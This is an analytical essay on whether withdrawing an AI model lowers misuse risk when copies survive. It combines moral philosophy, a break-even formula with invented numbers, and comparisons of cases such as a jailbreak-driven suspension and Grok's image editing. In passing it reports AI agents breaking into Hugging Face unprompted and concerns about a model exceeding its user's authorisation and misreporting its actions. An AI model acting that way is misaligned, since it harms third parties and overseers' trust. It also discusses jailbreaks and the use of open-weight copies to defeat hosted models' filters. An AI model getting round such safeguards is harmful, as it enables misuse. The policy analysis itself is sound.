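Even if a withdrawal influences nobody, a developer might not want to be the one supplying the means of harm. The standard reply is that someone else will supply them anyway. Tony Blair, then British prime minister, made this argument to defend arms exports in July 2002, warning that otherwise "someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will*).

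The philosopher Bernard Williams tested this reply with a story about a chemist called George, which *Bernard Williams and Moral Dilemmas* quotes. George needs work, and his family is suffering because his wife has to support them while their children are small. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older man answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to someone without scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

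Taking the job seems right if only the consequences matter, because George's family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong. In *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), he traces it to "negative responsibility", the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Under that doctrine, George must abandon a conviction at the centre of his life because of what another chemist wants. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's actions and deepest commitments.

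Williams does not think a person should always put integrity first. In a companion story, a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 captives by shooting one himself. If he refuses, a soldier will shoot them all. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though not simply because it would save more lives.

A careful host that shuts down a model may send its misusers to a service without filters, just as George's refusal would give the job to a keener man. If the switch would cause only slightly more harm, Williams's argument gives the host some room to refuse to take part. If many more people would die, the host is closer to Jim's position. But a company hasn't built a life around its convictions as George has, so the argument seems weaker for a company deciding whether to sell a dangerous model than for an engineer who resigns to avoid working on it.

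### Whether it really makes no difference

Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He judges acts by their consequences, so he accepts the excuse when it is true. But it is often false when one counts all the consequences.

A scientist who refuses a job like George's can look for more useful research, whereas the person who takes the job instead might not have done useful work otherwise. A refusal on principle may also make colleagues think slightly less of weapons research, and the scientist can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover accepts that these effects will sometimes be too small to matter, for example if the scientist is obscure and has a large family to feed.

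If taking the job is still better after all this, Glover thinks a refusal is hard to defend. Someone who refuses anyway would be following what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world but not through him. Glover admires many people who live by this principle, but objects that others will probably be harmed so that they can keep their own hands clean. If a developer withdraws a model on this principle, those harmed might be hospitals that lose a tool for repairing their software, or the victims of a criminal who has moved to an unmonitored copy.

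Glover also considers people who each do a small part of a large harm. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each steals one plate of beans. The following week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but all the plates end up empty. Glover concludes that each bandit has still done a hundredth of the total harm, or one lunch's worth.

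This argument answers a host that says its contribution to online fraud is too small to matter, but not one whose customers would all move to a competitor and commit the same frauds there. If one bandit stayed at home, the villagers would keep a hundred beans, whereas closing this host would leave the number of frauds unchanged.

Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that an act which makes no difference by itself can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Under this principle, two equally capable hosts, A and B, can't excuse themselves by pointing to each other. The principle is more useful for assigning blame than for deciding what A should do, because A still can't prevent any harm unless B withdraws too. A can reasonably offer to withdraw if B does.

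### When the excuse works

Exporters who sell arms to oppressive governments often claim that the buyer would find weapons somewhere else anyway. In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, the philosopher James Christensen gives three reasons why selling may still make things worse. An extra seller pushes down the price, so the buyer can afford more weapons. The seller's weapons may be better than anyone else's. And a country that sells to such a government has no chance of persuading others to stop. Christensen admits that the first reason has a weakness, since lower prices also reduce what other oppressive states earn from their exports.

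The same tests work fairly well for AI models:

| Situation | Example | Does "someone else will supply it" excuse the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Other models give the same help as easily | The exploit demonstration in Amazon's report on Fable 5 | Largely, for that one ability |
| Other tools take more effort or reach fewer people | Grok's public image editing | No, because many users will not switch |
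| No other model is as good | The most difficult attacks by Mythos 5 | No |
| The supplier created the alternatives by publishing weights | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Not for publishing, though deleting the file later may achieve little |
| Each supplier points to the others | Hosts A and B | For not acting alone, but not for refusing to act together |

George's laboratory exists to develop weapons, whereas most people use a general AI model for harmless work, so arms sales are again a closer comparison. Christensen thinks that the arms trade can be legitimate, because states need weapons to protect their citizens, but that it is wrong to sell weapons to governments that will use them for oppression. By that reasoning, a host's first duty is to stop serving users it has reason to think are misusing the model. It would need to withdraw the whole model only if it could not identify enough of these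 users, or if the harm was too great to risk.

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't later choose to take them back. Christensen makes a similar point about arming rebels. A country that sends jets to support a rebel group can recall them if the rebels begin to kill civilians, but it can't take back guns it has given them or "untrain" their fighters. Hosting a model is like sending the jets, publishing its weights is like giving the guns, and what users have learned is like the training. The complicity argument therefore applies most strongly to the decision to publish. Deleting the file afterwards may be decent, but it doesn't end the developer's part in what the copies make possible.

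### What followed the Fable 5 suspension

A withdrawal might also lead other developers and governments to act differently. Williams accepts that people treat what someone has done as a guide to what is permissible, but notes that this depends on how public the act is and who did it. He thinks George is too obscure to set a precedent, but Anthropic and the US government are not.

Such influence can build on itself, which Glover calls a spiral. A small political party that wins more votes looks more electable, so it wins still more next time. Likewise, one developer's restraint could make restraint easier for the next developer, and one refusal could make the next easier. But Glover warns that we often can't tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow, so it is too easy to claim in advance that one will happen.

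Five later changes could be examples of the suspension's influence. The clearest is the draft framework for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote that "these events have made clear" the need for a consistent way to assess them, and began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do, including weaker AI models.
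- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can find or obtain the technique.

Anthropic promised to begin deploying countermeasures immediately against the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to cripple a power grid. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could find the same flaws. The suspension therefore led to a framework that would probably weigh against another shutdown for the same reason. The framework is useful, but supporters of withdrawals would have hoped for a different precedent.

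The second change, earlier government access to new models, is partly linked to the suspension, which probably strengthened a policy that already existed. Anthropic promised this access in the post that announced Fable 5's return, and Fortune (2026) interpreted the promise as a way to avoid more such delays. But Anthropic said the promise also built on nearly two years of testing with government partners, and President Trump had signed an executive order on AI vetting on 2 June, ten days before the suspension. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the order set up a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release.

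On 26 June, OpenAI announced that only government-approved customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol for now. AP reports that the administration had requested this, but does not attribute the request to the suspension two weeks earlier. The suspension probably influenced how OpenAI responded, but the executive order could have led to the same request without it.

The link is weaker for OpenAI's decision in late September to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, researchers discussed whether the model would stay within what its user had authorised and report its actions accurately. Those concerns are about the model's own conduct, whereas the June dispute was about people getting past safeguards. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, connected the danger to the July attack on Hugging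 Face by OpenAI's agents. That attack seems more likely to have influenced OpenAI's decision than the suspension of a competitor's model.

On 30 September, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to safety concerns, and there is no evidence that the June suspension influenced it. The decision looks more like Anthropic's own choice in April to offer Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Any precedent for cautious releases in 2026 may therefore have come from Anthropic, before the government intervened.

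People can also draw the wrong lesson from a precedent. Williams argues that following a good example leads to bad results only when people overlook a relevant difference between the two cases. If officials treat every jailbreak as they treated Amazon's, they may shut down useful models over trivial findings. Researchers might also hesitate to report a jailbreak if they think everyone, including them, could lose access to the model. There is no sign of this so far, and Anthropic has since opened a programme for outsiders to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. But a developer that wants candid reports has good reason to fear another shutdown like the one in June.

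### The costs of a symbolic withdrawal

A withdrawal that mainly sends a message may do harm by drawing attention to the surviving copies. In June, for example, Kilo told readers about the Kimi weights in an article on doing without Fable and Mythos. Nobody knows whether any misusers acted on such advice. The apparent fall in downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests that withdrawal did not draw more people to the copies in that case. A quiet deletion probably gets too little public interest to attract many new users, but a dramatic government order might attract them.

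A withdrawal may also make people feel safer than they are. A hospital that hears about a shutdown might delay a software update because its staff believe the danger has passed. This is plausible, but there seems to be no evidence that it has happened after any of these withdrawals. A developer can lower the risk by saying that copies remain and what people should do about them. This need not weaken the withdrawal's message, because a company can refuse to supply something while admitting that others will.

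A symbolic measure could take the place of a useful one, because the supply of people who build safeguards is limited. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards, partly by moving staff from other teams. During the suspension, the company trained a classifier against a technique that gave attackers very little. Those employees might have found a more serious weakness in that time, but Anthropic has not said what they would otherwise have done. The suspension also led to the jailbreak framework, a measure that may work better than a shutdown.

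Finally, a withdrawal may push foreign users towards models that no government can switch off. The June order gave them a good reason to move, because it singled out foreign nationals. A bank in Frankfurt that ran an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept access to it through those 19 days. The rise in GLM's share on OpenRouter is only weak evidence that foreign users moved, since the figures don't separate users by country.

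## When withdrawal lowers risk: the cases compared

Users who leave a withdrawn model for a copy add to the risk only if they meant harm and can still do it there. A short formula shows how many of them can move before a withdrawal does more harm than good. As before, "copy" covers every surviving source of the ability, including rival models. Take all the harmful attempts that people would make on a hosted model in a month, and let:

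- *m* be the share of these attempts that the host's safeguards stop
- *p* be the success rate of the attempts that get past them
- *s* be the share of would-be misusers who move to a copy after the withdrawal
- *c* be their success rate with the copy, which has no safeguards

While the hosted model is online, a fraction (1 − m) × p of the attempts succeed. After the withdrawal, the fraction is s × c. If every success does the same harm, withdrawal lowers the risk only if:

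*s × c < (1 − m) × p*

Dividing the right-hand side by c gives the break-even share, the largest share of misusers who can move before the withdrawal raises the risk.

### Two invented examples

Both examples use invented numbers and start from 1,000 harmful attempts.

Suppose misusers make 1,000 attempts with a well-guarded model. Its safeguards stop 90% of them, and a fifth of the rest succeed, which makes 20 successes. A weaker copy never refuses, but only 12% of attempts with it succeed. If the host withdraws its model and half of the misusers move to the copy, their 500 attempts produce 60 successes, three times as many as before. Withdrawal reduces the number of successes only if fewer than one in six misusers move (0.02 ÷ 0.12).

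Now suppose that casual misusers make 1,000 attempts with a tool whose safeguards stop only 30% of them. Of the remaining 700 attempts, 90% succeed, which makes 630 successes. If the host withdraws the tool, a tenth of the misusers move to one that is more awkward to use and succeed half the time, so the number of successes falls to 50. Withdrawal would help even if everyone moved, because 1,000 attempts with a 50% success rate would produce 500 successes.

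Good safeguards therefore make withdrawal less useful, since they already stop most of what it would stop. But safeguards can weaken suddenly. If someone published a jailbreak that cut the well-guarded model's m from 0.9 to 0.2, successes would rise from 20 to 160, and a withdrawal that left 60 would be a clear improvement.

The increase from 20 to 60 depends on misusers who would do better with the copy but get it only when the hosted model disappears. Anyone who had compared the two would have switched already, so the withdrawal would not affect them. Misusers who haven't compared them probably exist, since most people use whatever they already have, but nobody knows how many there are. Some misusers will also move to another guarded service. If it is as capable and as well guarded as the old one, their move can't increase the number of successes.

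However, the formula counts single attempts, and a private copy lets people keep trying. Ten independent attempts at 12% give a 72% chance of at least one success. A host can close an account after the first blocked request. In the same example, that would hold the chance of success to about 2% if the person couldn't open another account. The break-even share then falls from one in six to about 3%. Such monitoring also has drawbacks for honest customers. For example, Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks.

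### How long the benefit lasts

As copies improve, withdrawing a model prevents less harm and can eventually increase it. Suppose the well-guarded model can do something that no copy can, so c starts at zero, and people make 1,000 harmful attempts a month. Withdrawing the model prevents 20 successes a month. After four months, about the shortest lag that testers have measured for hacking, a copy appears with a success rate of 12%, and half of the misusers start using it. They succeed 60 times a month, 40 more than if the hosted model were still available, so the gain of 80 is gone two months later. Bringing the hosted model back when the copy appeared would have been better, provided that misusers would again have chosen the easier service.

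When a copy is as capable as the hosted model, c equals p, and withdrawal lowers risk only if s < 1 − m. In other words, the share of misusers who move to the copy must be smaller than the share of attempts that were getting past the hosted model's safeguards. In the invented examples, that limit is 10% for the well-guarded model and 70% for the casual tool.

A late withdrawal is also more disruptive. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with hosted models, points out that Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on them. A developer that waits a year may break thousands of products customers have built on the model. By then, copies may already have removed much of the benefit of withdrawing it.

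### When the few who move do the most harm

Casual misusers are the most likely to give up after a withdrawal, so the people who switch to a remaining copy or substitute may be the most dangerous. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups.

If only a tenth of the well-guarded model's misusers move to the copy, which is below the break-even share, successes fall from 20 to 12. But if each success by the people who move does ten times as much harm as anyone else's, total harm rises from 38 units to 120, because the copy raises their success rate from 2% to 12%.

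The same problem is milder for the casual tool. Even if the tenth of misusers who switch to the copy do a hundred times as much harm per success as the rest, total harm still falls by 27%, because they succeed less often with the copy than they did with the tool. Determined misusers can reduce the benefit of such a withdrawal, but they can't make it increase total harm unless the copy works better for them than the original did.

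Applying the formula separately to each group of misusers is therefore safer than using one average. Skilled attackers are better at getting past safeguards, so they will usually have a lower m. They will usually also have a higher s. If the host's safeguards barely slow them down, they gain little by moving to a copy.

### Harms and losses outside the formula

The formula leaves out the model's lawful users. Most of them lose some convenience and can switch to a competitor, but if defenders find or repair flaws more slowly, other people are exposed too.

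Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a larger mathematical model that includes defenders. The paper is about whether to withhold an AI model in the first place, but much of its reasoning also applies to withdrawal. Each group finds an adequate substitute after a random time. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average, since they can steal or distil a model or buy access through intermediaries, and defenders take 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is one divided by its average time. After one year, that chance is 39% for attackers and 50% for defenders, so the restriction is more likely to be holding back the defenders it was meant to help than the attackers.

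That alone doesn't make the restriction a mistake. Opportunistic misusers have almost no other way to get the ability, so nearly all of them would still lack it after a year, and stopping them may be worth the delay to defenders. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to publishing weights with few restrictions, and each came out best for some values of the inputs. The ranking depends heavily on the baseline times, which are assumed, not measured. A government considering a withdrawal should estimate how quickly defenders, as well as attackers, can replace the model.

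Harm that a model causes by its own actions doesn't fit the formula either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody had asked them to, so there were no misusers who might have switched to another model. Withdrawal stops this kind of harm only from the instances the developer switches off. Other copies of the same weights, including those the developer keeps for testing, may behave the same way. But a different model may not have the same fault, so withdrawal can work well here even when customers have plenty of equally capable rivals to move to.

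Finally, a copy could weaken the safeguards on a hosted model that is still online, which would lower m. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where monitoring makes experiments harder.

### The eight cases

| Case | What survived | Remaining friction | Who the misusers were | Host's safeguards | Measured effect | Quality of evidence |
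|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Rivals that could reproduce the reported technique, but apparently no equal to Mythos 5 | Very low for the reported technique, high for the hardest attacks | Unknown; officials feared skilled attackers | Strong | No measure of attacks; eight other models reproduced the exploit demonstration | Fair on substitutes, none on harm |
| Distillation of Claude | Saved answers and the models trained on them | Low for a large company | Rival AI developers | Account bans, then limits on visible reasoning | Banned traffic moved to new accounts; later defences cut the data collected by 90–99% | Limited, since the counts are Anthropic's own |
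| GLM-5.3 derivative on Hugging Face | The original weights and a near-identical derivative | Low to download, moderate to run | Unknown | None on a private copy | None | Poor |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and LAION-5B | Re-uploaded weights, derivatives and old lists of links | Very low | Offenders using hobbyists' tools | None on a private copy | Model downloads fell by about 60% in 15 months, but offenders kept using derivatives | Weak, with no comparison model |
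| Grok's public image editing | Private Grok and nudify sites | Moderate, with no automatic public posting | Mostly casual users, with a persistent few | Very weak at first | Public sexualised images fell from 7,751 an hour to roughly 1,500 | Fair for public output, poor for the total |
| DeepSeek's app | The website and the weights | Low for the website, higher for the weights | Not mainly about misusers; users' own data was at risk | Little protection for users' data | New South Korean downloads stopped for about two months | Good on the orders, none on the data protected |
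| What users had learned | Known flaws, saved instructions and skills | None for saved answers | From novices to skilled attackers | Varied; off in the laboratory trial | 5.2% of novices with AI finished the core laboratory tasks, against 6.6% without | Randomised trial, but few successes and old models |
| DDoS-for-hire sites | Rival and reopened sites | Low | Mostly unskilled customers | None | Attacks fell by 20–40% for about six weeks in 2022, with no clear fall in 2023 | The best of the eight, though Christmas confuses it |

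Something useful to misusers remained in every case, and there is no good evidence that total harm fell lastingly in any of them. The rows can't be ranked by size of effect because each study counted something different. For example, an image posted by Grok is itself an abuse, while a download of Stable Diffusion 1.5 may just come from a server restarting.

The clearest falls in misuse came from restricting Grok and seizing the DDoS-for-hire sites, or booters. Like the invented casual tool, both had hardly any safeguards to lose and many customers who had chosen them because they were easy to use. Reuters reporters' tests of Grok allow a rough estimate of (1 − m) × p, since it complied with 82% of their prompts in one round and 67% in the next. Even if every alternative tool complied every time, between two-thirds and four-fifths of Grok's misusers would have had to switch for its closure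 to increase the number of images. The reporters wrote the prompts themselves, so Grok's true compliance rate could differ, but it would have to be much lower for a withdrawal to backfire.

Booters recovered within weeks, whereas Fontana and colleagues found that the abusive share of Grok's public image conversations was still in the low single digits on most days in February and March. This is probably because a new booter sells the same attack as the old one, while no other site could put a picture directly under a victim's post on X. The effect of a withdrawal seems to last longer when the product's reach is part of the harm, because people who copy the model don't get the product's audience.

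Fable 5 was closer to the well-guarded example. Its rivals could do what Amazon's researchers had made it do, so c was about equal to p for that technique. For the hardest attacks, c was probably close to zero in June, but (1 − m) × p was probably close to zero too, as long as nobody had a universal jailbreak.

Removing downloadable files didn't affect people who already had them, and people new to image generation soon had another base model to choose. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports a sharp rise in deepfake models on two hosting sites in August 2024, the month the image model Flux came out and Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5. Flux may explain part of the later fall in downloads of the older model. The GLM-5.3 removal was smaller still. It took down one person's derivative and affected none of the 442,064 downloads that Hugging Face's page for the original GLM-5.3 has shown.

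The DeepSeek restrictions differ from the other cases because they protected the people who obeyed them, and surviving copies don't undo that benefit. Withdrawal helps least against distillation, because a few large companies with thousands of accounts were able and determined to continue.

### How many people move

The formula's result depends heavily on s, which none of the eight cases measures directly for users of an AI model. Two sources provide partial evidence.

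About a quarter of the internet addresses that Vu and colleagues logged had visited more than one seized booter, so at least that share of customers apparently knew of alternatives. When police seized sites again in May 2023, visits to the booters that had reopened after the first operation fell by 70% but recovered within two weeks. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a smaller, more committed group of customers. That supports the worry about determined misusers, at least for crimes that people commit repeatedly.

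The other clue is the number of files that were re-uploaded. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 add-ons for recreating real people on CivitAI, which later banned them. Users re-uploaded about 5,000 of these, or roughly 15%, to Hugging Face. The share of users who kept the ability was probably much higher, because thousands of people can download a single re-upload and many would have kept their own copies.

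The closure of the forum MrDeepfakes is the best-known example of displacement, but the evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested each increase in posts on other sites by checking how often an unaffected section of the same site would show one as extreme. 4chan had only ten usable sections, so even the most extreme result possible would occur by chance one time in ten. On another site, posts labelled AI-generated rose significantly, but posts labelled "fakes" or "celebrities" did not. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its own deepfake forum, which is more persuasive evidence of displacement.

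### Letting in verified users only

A host can restrict a model without shutting it down. *Deployment Corrections* lists ways to do this, including approved-user lists, limits on how often people can use the model, and restrictions on particular functions. Most of these measures are available only to hosts.

Limiting a model to approved users has almost the same effect on misusers as withdrawing it fully. Misusers whom the host turns away can move to a copy in either case, so s × c is the same, but approved defenders keep their tool. If the vetting works, this is nearly always better than switching the model off, and the June order would have done less damage if it had let approved users keep Mythos 5.

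But the vetting has to check something relevant to how a person will use the model. On X, "verified" mostly meant that a user paid for a subscription, which didn't show what they wanted the pictures for. The government's test in June was nationality, which was of little use to Anthropic in judging whether someone was a defender.

Approved lists also favour large organisations that officials have heard of. Commey argues that independent maintainers add variety as well as numbers, because they look after different programs and work in different languages and countries. A list of a hundred big companies could leave out the volunteer who maintains a program that all of them use. *Deployment Corrections* suggests keeping a list ready, which would give a host time to find such people before an emergency.

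### Blocking one function

Blocking only the dangerous function keeps everything else available, and it may keep misusers on a service where the host can see them. Suppose the well-guarded model's host improves its safeguards to stop 95% of attempts instead of 90%, and 5% of the misusers respond by switching to the copy. The 950 attempts that remain produce 9.5 successes and the 50 that move produce 6, for a total of 15.5, compared with 20 before the change and 60 after the full withdrawal.

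The function to be withdrawn is hard to define. After X announced that Grok's account would no longer show real people in clothing "such as bikinis", it mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits, as Conger and colleagues reported. In the abusive conversations that Fontana and colleagues later confirmed, only 5.2% of requests were specifically for swimwear, while 54.1% were for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit. Without comparable figures from before the block, we can't tell how far it caused this pattern. In 28.4% of the conversations, users asked for a particular costume, typically by supplying a second picture to copy it from. The words of such a request may look harmless, so a filter has to examine both pictures and the conversation around them.

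A block can also leave open another way to use the same function. The day after X's announcement, Matthews (2026), writing in *The Washington Times*, found that people without a subscription could still alter pictures by clicking on them and choosing an edit button.

The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 had a narrower target and almost always blocked it, though it also hindered some ordinary programming work. The two cases suggest that a host can block a specific technique fairly reliably, but has to keep correcting a filter meant to block a broad purpose such as sexual humiliation, because users keep finding requests that it doesn't cover.

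Some functions are easier than others to withdraw separately. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 demonstration that customers could undo the safeguards of a hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by retraining it through the programming interface. A host can switch off retraining without affecting anyone who only sends the model questions.

### Slowing access

Limits on use work best against harms that take many requests. A cap of ten edited pictures a day would have prevented much of what Grok's heaviest users did, but it would not stop someone from making a single picture to target a former partner. Limits also do little against someone with many accounts. If a host allowed each account 100 requests a day, a distiller with 5,000 accounts could still collect 800,000 answers in under two days.

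A developer can also slow access by giving defenders a model before everyone else. For this to create a head start, a defender has to finish putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Under Commey's assumptions, the chance of that is:

*μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

Here μ is one divided by the average time defenders need, λ is one divided by the average time attackers need to find a substitute, and τ is the delay, with times measured in years. With Commey's baseline of 1.05 years for attackers and an invented average of six months for defenders, a two-week delay like Z.AI's gives a typical defender a 7% chance of finishing in time, while a six-month delay gives 52%. If defenders needed only a month on average, two weeks would give them a 36% chance. Faster repairs can help as much as a longer delay, and they still help after the model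 is public.

### When only a full withdrawal will do

All these measures require the host to know which users or functions to restrict. *Deployment Corrections* describes an invented scenario in which it doesn't. Someone leaks the weights of one company's model, and people use the leaked model to devise attacks on the filters of a second company's more capable model. The second model starts giving out many kinds of dangerous information, and its company can't repair the filters fast enough, so it removes all access. In the formula, m is falling by the hour and the leaked copy is still less capable than the hosted model, so withdrawal prevents harm that misusers can't yet do elsewhere. The company can restore the model once its filters work again, and it has good reason to hurry, because the copies will keep improving while the model is offline.
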